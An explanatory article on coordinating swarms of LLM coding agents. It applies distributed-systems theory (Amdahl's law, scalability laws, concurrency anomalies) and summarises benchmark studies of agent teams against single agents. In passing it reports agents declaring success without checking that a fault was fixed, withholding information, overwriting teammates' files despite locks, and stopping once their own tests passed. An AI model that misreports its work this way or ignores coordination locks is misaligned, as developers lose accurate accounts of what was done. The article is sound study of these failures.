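# How swarms of coding agents coordinate, and what carries over from distributed systems

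## What is a swarm of coding agents, and why compare it to a distributed system?

A swarm of coding agents is a group of programs, each driven by a large language model, that work at the same time on one codebase. A small swarm might be two or three agents working for one developer. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes sixteen agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Wilson Lin, 2026) reports runs of several hundred agents at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor.

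The agents in a swarm read and change the same code at the same time. People who build databases and computer networks have worked on this problem for about fifty years. Their field, distributed computing, has names for what goes wrong, designs that prevent some failures, and proofs that no design can prevent others. People who build swarms disagree about how much of this applies when the workers are language models.

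### One agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop and has tools, which are commands for reading a file, editing it, searching the code or running a program. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. An agent asked to fix failing tests runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The loop adds each tool's output to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step based on all of that text.

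An ordinary program, the harness, runs this loop. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. According to Anthropic's glossary, the harness's jobs include giving the model access to files, checking permissions and loading saved notes. It matters a good deal for coordination whether the model or the harness is responsible for applying a rule. A developer can write "always release your lock" into the model's instructions, but the model may not follow it. The developer can instead program the harness to release the lock every time.

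A model's context is the text it works from during one session, which includes the instructions, the conversation, the files the agent has read and the output of the commands it has run. Its length is limited, and near the limit Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early in the session. A new session starts without the old conversation. Carlini's agents each began in a fresh container with no context and spent significant time orienting themselves, so Carlini instructed them to keep progress files for the agents that came after them.

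The context is also the model's only source of information about the world, and a file in it is a copy from the moment of reading. If someone edits the file afterwards, the copy doesn't change, and an agent that acts on the outdated copy has made a stale read. Claude Code's harness partly addresses this by adding a note to the conversation when a file the agent read earlier changes on disk. Messages can also arrive late, since a correction the user types while a tool is running reaches the model only after the running tool calls finish.

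### Git, as far as a swarm needs it

Swarms usually share code through Git, the version control system that human programmers use. A repository holds a project's files and their history. A commit is one saved step in that history, and a branch is a named line of commits. Instead of editing the shared version directly, an agent can work in a clone, which is its own copy of the repository, or in a worktree, which has its own files and branch. Git's manual describes worktrees as several working directories attached to one repository. When the work is ready, the agent pushes its commits to the shared repository, and it pulls to get everyone else's.

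Git rejects a push if somebody else has pushed to the same branch first, because accepting it would discard the other person's commits. The solution, according to GitHub's *Dealing with non-fast-forward errors*, is to fetch the other changes, merge them with one's own and push again. A merge combines two versions that grew from a common ancestor. If both sides changed the same lines in different ways, the result is a textual conflict. For each conflicted file, according to Git's manual, Git records the ancestor's version and both changed versions, and somebody has to decide what to keep. Git compares the text of the code, not its behavior, so two edits can also merge without a textual conflict and then fail to work together, which is a semantic conflict.

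### Two agents and one small task

The UT Austin course slides *Parallel subagents* describe two tasks that look independent. Agent A changes the file src/api.py. Agent B reads that file and writes tests for it in tests/api.py. Suppose src/api.py contains a function that looks up a customer's account and returns an empty value if there is none, and A's job is to make it raise an error instead. The agents follow the cycle of Carlini's harness, where each has a private clone.

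1. Each agent claims its task by writing a small text file into a folder called current_tasks and pushing it. Had both picked the same task, Git would have forced the slower one to choose again. Each agent knows of the other's claims only as of its last pull.
2. Each agent works in its private copy, which may be old from the start. Claude Code, for instance, by default bases a new worktree on the shared repository's main branch, but Anthropic's guide to worktrees says it fetches that branch only if nobody has done so in the last 24 hours. An agent can therefore begin with code that is nearly a day out of date.
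3. B reads the function, sees that it returns an empty value, and writes tests that expect one. Meanwhile A rewrites the function in its own copy. Nothing has changed on B's disk, so a harness that watches B's files for changes has nothing to report.
4. A finishes, pulls, merges and pushes. B runs its tests against the old function, and they pass.
5. Git rejects B's push, so B pulls. The merge goes through cleanly, since the two agents edited different files, and B's second push succeeds. The shared code now has the new function next to tests that demand the old one.
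6. Each agent removes its claim. If B ran the tests once more after merging, it has found the failure and has to work out which side is wrong. If not, some third agent will run into it, and may well "fix" it by undoing A's change.

The slides give a rule for spotting conflicting tasks in advance. Two tasks are independent only if neither writes a file that the other reads or writes. Here task A writes src/api.py and task B reads it, so they conflict even though their names and outputs differ. Separate worktrees don't eliminate such conflicts, and the slides list the belief that they do as a common misunderstanding. B's private copy protects its unfinished work from A, but it also kept B from seeing what A had done. The slides also point out that the rule misses some dependencies, because two agents whose files don't overlap can still rely on a shared assumption that is changing.

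### The four shared properties

A distributed system is a set of computers, or nodes, that work on a common job. Each node has its own memory. The nodes have no shared clock and no shared view of the system's overall state, and they coordinate by sending messages. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that a team of language-model agents has the same structure, and name four properties they share.

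| Property | Nodes in a distributed system | Agents in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Each works from local memory, with no global clock or state | Each works from its own context and sees only part of the task and the team |
| Communication | They exchange packets of data | They exchange messages and prompts in ordinary language |
| Concurrency | They operate on shared data at the same time | They work at the same time and may use stale information, contradict each other or overwrite each other's work |
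| Fallibility | They crash, fall out of sync or return corrupted results | They stall, or produce false or incorrect output that spreads through the team |

Independence and concurrency fit the example well, since B's useless tests came from a private copy and from A's working at the same moment. Communication fits less neatly. Mieczkowski and colleagues describe agents as exchanging messages rather than sharing state directly, but Carlini had built no channel for messages between agents, and whatever one agent learned of another's work came through the repository. Workers who coordinate by reading and writing a common store look more like the users of a database than like nodes on a network. (When they turn to consistency, Mieczkowski and colleagues do treat task plans and code repositories as shared state.)

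They concede two differences. First, nodes follow a fixed, formally specified protocol, whereas agents write to each other in natural language, which is ambiguous. A message such as "the API is finished" can arrive intact and still mislead if the reader was thinking of error handling and the sender was not. Second, classical models mostly assume well-defined failures, such as crashes, but an agent's errors can be errors of meaning, and they occur with some probability rather than under fixed conditions. Other nodes can notice when a crashed node goes silent, while an error of meaning may give no such signal, as when B's tests passed.

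Mieczkowski and colleagues think these mismatches make the comparison more useful, because researchers can use decades of existing theory where the comparison holds and can see from the mismatches where new theory is needed. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it means that hardly any finding could count against the comparison as a whole. It has to be judged instead by its particular predictions, some of which Mieczkowski and colleagues tested with teams of up to five agents on small programming tasks.

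### Distributed, or merely concurrent

Two activities are concurrent if they overlap in time. A distributed system is concurrent, but its parts also run on different machines, and the network between them can delay or lose messages. A node that receives nothing from another node cannot determine whether that node has crashed or is only slow, and this uncertainty causes much of the field's difficulty.

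Many swarms have no such network between their members. Lin writes that each run at Cursor had one large machine to itself, to avoid the complexity of distributed systems. Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature, are also local. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the task list and each agent's mailbox (its queue of incoming messages) are files on the user's own computer, and the harness locks files so that two agents cannot claim the same task. On a single machine, all processes share one clock, and the operating system tracks which of them are still running. Such a swarm most resembles a database or a program with many threads. Lin also asks whether the concurrency mechanisms of databases could help Git and Cargo, the build tool for Rust, which both rely on shared locks that caused no trouble when one person used them.

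By contrast, Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the notice for a talk by two Cursor engineers, describes cloud agents that each have their own virtual machine. The agents' models often run on a provider's servers, so a timeout or rate limit can cut off one agent while the others keep working.

Even on one machine, though, each agent's context is private memory that other agents can't write to. The harness can add a note, but the model still has to take it into account. So the most important delay in a swarm is probably the time between when an agent reads something and when it acts on it, rather than network delay. The agent may do a lot of work during that time.

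### Apply the old tools, or adapt them?

The most direct case for the comparison comes from Christopher Meiklejohn, who worked on databases at Basho Technologies and then did research on distributed programming. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, begins with two Claude Code instances in separate worktrees. Each created a database migration, a numbered file that changes the structure of a database. Both chose the number 267, with different contents, and the second file silently overwrote the first. Database engineers have known this as a lost update since the 1970s. (Git normally reports two different new files with the same name as a conflict, and Meiklejohn does not explain how this pair got past it.)

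Meiklejohn's claim is that such failures are inevitable wherever several autonomous processes share state, and that better prompts will not remove them. The post gives five categories:

- Conflicts and stale reads, as when an agent starts fixing a bug that another agent resolved ten minutes ago.
- Failure and recovery. An agent runs out of context or stops responding halfway through a task, and the others have to detect this and pick up the work.
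- Ordering without a clock. One agent sees a bug report before it sees that the bug already belongs to somebody else, so two agents fix it.
- Partitions, in which timeouts or long tasks leave agents out of touch, and their work drifts apart until somebody merges it.
- Byzantine faults, where a process goes on running normally but its output is wrong. An agent invents a plausible fix that passes its own tests, and another agent builds on it.

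Meiklejohn names a classical answer for most of these. Version vectors, for example, are counters kept with each copy of some data that show which updates the copy already includes. Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, are data structures that reach the same result whatever order the updates arrive in. Meiklejohn goes too far in writing that "None of this has made it into the multi-agent stack yet." Carlini's harness was already using Git to settle rival claims a month before the post, and Cursor had tried locks before that. The claim better describes the research frameworks that the post reviews. In one of them, MetaGPT, agents publish documents to a shared pool, where each agent can see what the others have produced but not whether the version it is reading is out of date.

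Meiklejohn's March post calls it an open question whether the classical answers will work for agents, because agents hallucinate, lose context and decide confidently on incomplete information. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, published in May, Meiklejohn (2026) says the underlying coordination problems are the same and expects the field to start "applying the full toolkit", but adds that the tools need adapting to the "semantic messiness" of language models. By then Meiklejohn had begun to build such a system. *Caucus V1* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a first version that puts the coordination into the software that runs the agents, instead of relying on role-play and prompts.

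A textbook lock or transaction should work for agents more or less as soon as someone installs it, if the problems are the same and the tools carry over unchanged. If the tools need adapting, it will work only after someone changes what it checks or who operates it.

Cursor's experience favours the second bet, or something more pessimistic. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin says the company first tried to model its swarm on distributed computing and organizational design, but "not all of them work for agents". For example, agents failed to release their locks. Lin doesn't say how many such failures there were, and Cursor has a product to sell. But a company gains little by advertising what did not work, so this remark is easier to believe than its success stories.

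The right fix depends largely on what went wrong. When an agent acts on an old version of a file, a program can compare version numbers and refuse the write, a check that hardly depends on the agent's intelligence. When an agent forgets a lock, the classical design is sound but the agent has used it badly, which suggests that the harness should handle locking. Two agents may also have up-to-date files but incompatible goals. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), describes planning agents that knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes to the same files because they held "two pictures of reality". Lin writes that no merge tool can fix a disagreement.

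## When does a team of agents do better than one agent?

A team can finish a job sooner than one agent because its members work at the same time. It can also produce better code because together they read, write and test more than one agent would. Parallel computing has a well-developed theory of how much time a team can save, but it covers quality less, since a calculation split across many processors should give the same answer as it would on one. With coding agents, however, most of the gains that researchers have measured are in quality, and teams usually cost several times as much as a single agent.

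### How much time can a team save?

Some parts of a job can go on side by side, and others have to wait. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a team can gain. Let p be the share of the work that several workers can do at once, and let s be the number of workers. The speedup S is the time one worker needs divided by the time the team needs:

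S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes one worker an hour, and a fraction p of the work can be split evenly among s workers. The serial part takes 1 − p hours regardless of the number of workers, and the rest takes p/s hours. With five workers and p = 0.9, the total is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28 hours, so the team is 3.57 times as fast as one worker. At p = 0.5 it is 1.67 times as fast, and at p = 0.2 only 1.19 times. Even with an unlimited number of workers, the speedups for these three values of p cannot exceed 10, 2 and 1.25, respectively.

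Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) also gives Gustafson's alternative, in which the job grows with the team, so more workers do more in the same time. The speedup is then (1 − p) + ps, or 4.6 for five workers at p = 0.9. In software, the extra work might be running more tests.

Neither formula includes a cost for coordination. Gunther's Universal Scalability Law adds one:

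C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here C is the work that N workers finish per hour, relative to one worker. The coefficient a stands for contention, the time workers lose queueing for something that only one of them can use at a time, such as a lock. The coefficient b stands for coherency delay, which *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) defines as the delay from making local copies of data consistent with each other. The b term contains N(N − 1) because each of the N workers may have to catch up with changes from each of the N − 1 others.

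If b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with a = 1 − p, and throughput keeps rising towards a ceiling. If b is positive, throughput peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b), and each worker added after that makes the whole team slower. *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) describes throughput beyond the peak as "retrograde". The table uses invented coefficients, a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, which put the peak just below ten workers.

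| Workers | Throughput with contention only (b = 0) | Throughput with coherency delay as well (b = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 3.57 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 4.26 |
| 20 | 10.26 | 3.48 |
| 50 | 14.49 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 16.81 | 0.95 |

In this example a hundred workers get slightly less done than one.

Measurements of coding agents only partly support the b term's assumption that every pair of agents adds overhead. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) recorded every message and file access in 1,902 runs of small programming tasks. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, as the b term would suggest, but levelled off in the largest teams, of up to sixteen agents, as agents switched to broadcasts. Much of the growth came from a round of introductions at the start of each run, which matters less the longer the job lasts. The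 amount of messaging also depended heavily on the task. When each of sixteen agents owned one step of a processing chain, an agent exchanged direct messages with 0.28 others on average, out of a possible fifteen.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents to web projects helps at first, then roughly breaks even, and finally brings smaller and smaller gains while total use of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for, keeps rising. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but not of a peak in finished work per hour. The curve in the table shows what could happen to a large swarm, but nobody has yet fitted a and b to one.

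### Small teams on small tasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. All members of a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team received a complete specification and ready-made tests for twenty Python functions, and had to write each function in its own file. The functions made up a maths library, a program for analysing sales data or a program for drawing vector graphics.

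The researchers varied p by changing which functions depended on which. In the highly parallel version (p = 0.9), eighteen of the twenty functions were independent. In the mixed version (p = 0.5), ten formed a chain, each building on the one before, and in the highly serial version (p = 0.2), the chain had sixteen functions. The researchers ran every combination five times. In each round, the harness showed each agent the task list, all the agents replied at once, and the harness carried out the edits and test runs they requested.

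In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the run and gave each chain to a single agent. As predicted, highly parallel tasks sped up most, mixed tasks less, and serial tasks hardly at all. On the highly parallel tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed clearly below the speedup Amdahl's law predicts, while Claude's shortfall was not statistically significant.

Amdahl's figure is not a strict limit here, though, because his formula assumes that everyone else waits while the serial part runs. In these tasks, one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote the independent functions. If all functions take equally long, five agents could finish the mixed version twice as fast as one agent, compared with 1.67 times as fast under Amdahl's formula. For the highly parallel version, a perfect schedule would give a speedup of 5, compared with 3.57. The order of the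 results supports Amdahl's reasoning, but the teams lost more speed to other causes than the comparison with his formula suggests.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks and could discuss their choices. The median team was now slower than a single agent.

| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents chose their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
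| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between the slowest agent and the average, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Token multiple minus speedup | 0.02 | 1.17 |

In one Gemini run, all three agents claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. Agents also replaced files that teammates had written in earlier rounds, even though the harness had a file lock against simultaneous edits, and they tried to write functions whose dependencies didn't exist yet. Teams that chose their own tasks sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. They also had more idle rounds, in which an agent sent messages but finished nothing. One Claude agent reported for thirteen rounds in a row that it was still blocked and standing by.

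Teams whose agents chose their own tasks were delayed less by stragglers, which are workers that take much longer than the rest. MapReduce, a classical system for processing large amounts of data, handles stragglers by giving a slow task to a second worker and using whichever result arrives first. The agents did something similar by picking up unfinished tasks. With fixed assignments, no agent could take over a slow agent's task. The difference between the two kinds of team was largest on the mixed and serial tasks.

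The last row of the table is a team's token use, as a multiple of one agent's, minus its speedup. A team that used four times the tokens and finished three times as fast would score 1. For assigned teams, the two were about equal overall, but on serial tasks they used 5.83 times the tokens on average for a speedup of 1.13. Among teams that chose their own tasks, larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

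In the two experiments that Mieczkowski and colleagues describe as a comparison of centralized and decentralized teams, the "centre" was a program that the researchers had written, and it knew every dependency in advance. A model acting as leader would have to discover the dependencies, use tokens on planning and sometimes get the plan wrong, and the study doesn't measure these effects. The study probably also overstates how well the self-organizing teams did, because the researchers repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and dropped those that kept failing. All 91 repeats were of teams that chose their own tasks. Finally, the tasks were tiny. When the whole job is to write one short function, discussing who should write it takes up a large part of the time.

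### Larger jobs

The gain from using a team also depends on the task outside these twenty functions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks. It found that results get worse when the way a team coordinates doesn't suit the structure of the task. The paper's model, which uses measured properties of the system and the task, predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

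*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate as it saw fit, on tasks that required building whole programs. It mainly used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a main agent can start subagents, each with its own conversation, and collect their results. The tasks came from two benchmarks, both scored with hidden tests. NL2Repo gives agents a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench gives them a program's documentation and a copy of the program they can run but whose source code they cannot see.

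Lyu and colleagues drew thirty tasks at random from each benchmark and repeated the ProgramBench comparison with three generations of OpenAI's Sol models.

| Benchmark and model | Hidden tests passed, one agent | Hidden tests passed, with subagents | Cost multiple | Mean minutes, one agent and with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 | 26.6 and 19.3 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | 39.3 and 40.2 |
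| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 | 18.0 and 24.0 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 | 60.8 and 52.4 |

Teams scored about 1 to 5 percentage points higher than a single agent, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. These gains are hard to distinguish from chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and repeating the comparison changed the winner on ten of the thirty tasks. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task on which the single agent did very badly. All four averages favour the team, which is better evidence than any one of them alone. At equal cost, however, the single agent did as well or better. When the subagents used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, cheaper model, teams scored below the single agent on both benchmarks.

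Subagents gave the team an early lead only on NL2Repo, where it passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. NL2Repo's tests check modules separately, so each module can pass its tests as soon as a subagent has written it. ProgramBench tests the whole program, and nothing passes until an agent has written the file that joins the modules. Writing that file is part of the serial work, in Amdahl's terms. The main agent with subagents wrote it after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes for the single agent.

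*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered more products and more kinds of task. It reports 2,124 runs of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. The table gives the percentage of tasks each product solved completely, first without subagents and then with them.

| Kind of task | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one issue in an existing project (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
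| Translating code into another language (RepoZero) | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| Building a library from a specification (NL2Repo) | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| Long development work in dependent steps (LoopsBench) | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

No product completely solved a ProgramBench task with or without subagents, though subagents raised Codex's share of passed tests from 53.5% to 58.3%. Across all tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code did worse with subagents and Codex did slightly better, but only the losses were statistically significant.

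Subagents never improved results on small repairs, and they made results much worse for two of the products. Across the four benchmarks of longer tasks, the average effect on passed tests improved as the programs got larger, from a loss of 8.3 points on RepoZero to a gain of 4.3 on LoopsBench. The clearest benefit was on LoopsBench, which is surprising because its steps depend on each other. Subagents improved quality there, but all three products took longer. The sample had only 28 LoopsBench tasks, so Claude Code's rise from 7.1% to 21.4% amounts to four more tasks solved.

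Subagents raised token use to between 1.41 and 3.31 times that of a single agent, depending on the product. Even Codex, the only product that solved more tasks overall with subagents, used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with them and 7.7 million without. Run time went up in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. When a product solved a task both with and without subagents, using them cut run time by at least a fifth in only 12.6% of cases.

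Time limits probably explain some of the losses, because an agent that has to stop after 40 minutes can't spend much of that time on delegation. Li and colleagues describe one ProgramBench task with a 40-minute limit. Claude Code's runs on the benchmark lasted almost 39 minutes on average and passed under 2% of the tests in either mode. Lyu and colleagues allowed up to four hours and used a newer model, and a single Claude Code agent passed 90.7% of the tests on ten tasks from the same benchmark.

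### What do the extra agents contribute?

Subagents helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, so Lyu and colleagues examined those tasks to find out why. One task was to rebuild atlas, a tool for managing database schemas. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests for $2.20, and with subagents it passed 77% for $31.00. The researchers then gave the single agent one extra instruction, to try out the original program's whole public interface before writing code and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. With that instruction, it passed 75% for $3.80.

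The single agent had stopped too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs on hard tasks and found that every one ended right after the agent's own checks passed. On one database tool, the agent never ran its program against a reachable database. In the runs with subagents, the subagents supplied the missing checks and wrote almost none of the code. Across five hard tasks, including atlas and one that the researchers later set aside, the main agents started 151 subagents, none of which wrote any of the final product.

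Over all sixteen hard tasks, subagents added 8.8 points on average and the extra instruction added 6.7. The median gains were 4.9 for subagents and 1.3 for the instruction, so the instruction helped a lot on a few tasks and little on most. It did not help when the same model ran in a different harness. NL2Repo has no original program to try out, so the researchers told agents to check every example in the specification instead, and scores fell.

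Newer models need less of this kind of help. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent worked longer before stopping and reached 88% on atlas, and subagents added only 2 points. Across the hard tasks, the average gain from subagents shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, although GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents wrote a good part of the code.

A small side experiment also suggests that feedback matters more than the number of agents. On one NL2Repo task, single agents working without visible tests passed 71.5% of a set of hidden tests, and teams passed 82.0%. When the agents could run some other tests from the hidden suite, a single agent passed 86.7% of the same set, and two teams passed 86.1% and 87.0%.

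*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. In its harness, a lead agent delegated work to other agents. Teams scored higher than single agents at three to seven times the cost. The workers were most useful for exploring the original program before the team wrote any code. A lead that delegated only this exploration scored as well as one that also delegated writing and testing, at half the cost. The explorers could be cheap models because they only gathered information for the lead. Scores kept rising as the number of cheap explorers went from two to sixteen, while extra programmers and testers stopped helping beyond four. On Commit0, a benchmark that gives agents the layout of the code in advance, delegating the writing worked best.

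The two studies disagree about how task difficulty affects the gains from using a team, since Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks. Their single agents made only about twenty tool calls per task, so they may have stopped too early even on the easy ones.

A subagent also starts with an empty context, while an agent that has worked for hours carries a long history. To test whether this matters, Lyu and colleagues took code from single agents whose progress had slowed. They let one agent continue in its old session and gave the same code to a series of new three-hour sessions, each starting empty. The new sessions were ahead after the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two models.

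In five of the six the final scores were close, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the early lead was under one point. The exception was delta, a program for viewing differences between files, with GPT-6.1 Sol. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The new sessions read the manual and tried other features. When each approach had cost $153 in total, two series of fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, a team that started from nothing had 90.1%, and the agent that kept its old conversation had 82.5%. (Cursor's engineers likewise think that small contexts matter more than parallelism.)

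Fresh context cannot explain all of the team's advantage, because on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol the single agent stayed behind the team even with new sessions. The difference there may come from how the agents organized their code. The single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team split its program among 22 files, and smaller modules are easier to test and change separately. But this is a correlation in one pair of runs, and on lightningcss, a tool that compresses style sheets, a single agent also wrote one large file and finished level with the team. Lyu and colleagues report modularity as an observation and did not test its effect.

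### How much of the benefit comes from working in parallel?

One agent could do most of these things by itself, one after another. It could check more before it stops, start again with an empty conversation and divide its code into modules. The six comparisons above included a test of this, in which the researchers also gave the slowed-down code to a new team. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team did about as well as the series of single sessions at equal cost, and with GPT-6.1 Sol it did about 1.5 points worse. The team did get its gains sooner, as parallel work should allow.

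Some benefits require more than one agent, but the agents don't always have to run at the same time. Li and colleagues examined 131 pairs of runs in which subagents had helped. In one pair, the main agent and a subagent each wrote a replacement for the same game program, and the main agent combined the better parts. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's version did not build. In another, a subagent found a mathematical condition that the main agent needed for a security exercise. Independent attempts and second opinions like these would be just as useful if the agents worked one after the other. Running at the same time matters when agents split up the work. For example, eight subagents prepared supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the core of a text-extraction library, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds.

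Such savings were rare in ordinary use. The teams of Samway and colleagues usually took longer than a single agent, up to 3.8 times as long when the lead waited for its workers. The clearest savings come from much longer runs by Lyu and colleagues, who told agents to keep improving their program until time ran out and told the main agent to use many subagents. On lightningcss, a team reached 77.7% in four hours for $269, while a single agent needed 18.2 hours and $435 to reach 77.1%. Jobs this large, with an existing program to compare against, are more like Carlini's compiler project than like fixing a bug.

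Even then, a team can do worse than a single agent. On solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity, three GPT-5.6 Sol teams ended between 46% and 57%, while the single agent reached 66%. In one team run, the main agent added a check that wrongly rejected some valid programs. Its own 27 tests afterwards were all one-line programs, and none triggered the check. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team led 85.4% to 73.0% after four hours. The single agent took 20 hours to spend the same $181 as the team, and by then it was 6.7 points ahead.

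## How do teams of agents fail, and how many of the failures are about timing?

The faulty check that held back one of the solar teams is a mistake an agent working alone could have made, but the failing tests that agents A and B left in the shared code came from the order in which the two read and wrote. Locks and transactions can prevent timing failures like this one but can't fix a badly tested check, so their value to a swarm depends on how often timing causes failures.

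### Fourteen ways to fail

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely cited catalogue of failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it from traces, complete records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. They used seven existing multi-agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, which write software. Human experts read about 150 traces without a fixed list of categories, named the problems they saw, and refined the names until they agreed on how to apply them. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled a larger set, for a total of 1,642 traces, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

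| Group | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps that are already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Reasoning one way and acting another | 13.2% |
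| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding useful information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |

The percentages are shares of all failures found, and one trace can contain several. The models were those of 2024 and early 2025, from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, so the shares may be different today.

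A later measurement comes from IBM and some of the same Berkeley researchers. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in server systems. Failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash showed 2.6 different failure modes on average, compared with 5.3 for the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history in 24% of its traces and Gemini never did. Incorrect checking was the strongest predictor of failure, as agents announced success without confirming that the fault was gone. (The article also lists incorrect checking among the errors that runs can survive.)

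### Stale reads, lost updates and write skew

None of the fourteen failure modes is defined by timing. Database researchers do have names for different timing errors, which they call concurrency anomalies. They call a concurrent run serializable if doing its operations one at a time, in some order, could have produced the same result. Three anomalies matter most for code.

*Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the stale read with a renamed function. Agent A reads utils.py and starts writing main.py, which calls the function f_A. While A is working, agent B renames f_A.

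```
utils.py when A reads it:       def f_A(x): ...
utils.py when A finishes:       def func_A(x): ...
main.py, as A writes it:        from utils import f_A    # fails
```

If B had gone first, A would have used the new name. If A had gone first, B could have found the call and changed it too.

A lost update happens when two agents read the same version of a file, change different parts of it, and each write the whole file back.

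```
utils.py at the start:    slow parse(), broken save()
A writes back:            fast parse(), broken save()
B writes back:            slow parse(), fixed save()
```

B's version replaces A's, and the faster parse() disappears without an error message. If the agents worked in separate clones, Git would normally catch this by rejecting B's push. The danger is greater when agents write to the same folder or memory store. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

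Write skew is harder to see, because the agents write to different places. Suppose that two files both check incoming orders:

```
api.py:       check(order); enqueue(order)
worker.py:    check(order); save(order)
```

Suppose one agent has to speed up api.py and another worker.py. Each reads both files, sees that the other file also checks the order, and removes the check from its own, so no check remains. Git finds no textual conflict, and a database that detects only two writes to the same item would also miss the problem. If the agents had taken turns, the second would have seen that its check was the only one left.

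The same anomalies can affect messages. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent broadcasts a plan, another sends a correction, and a third, working from a stale read of its mailbox, starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it.

### How slow inference widens the window

Each anomaly can occur only if another agent makes a change between a read and the write that depends on it. A tool call usually takes milliseconds, while a model may take seconds or minutes to produce its next step.

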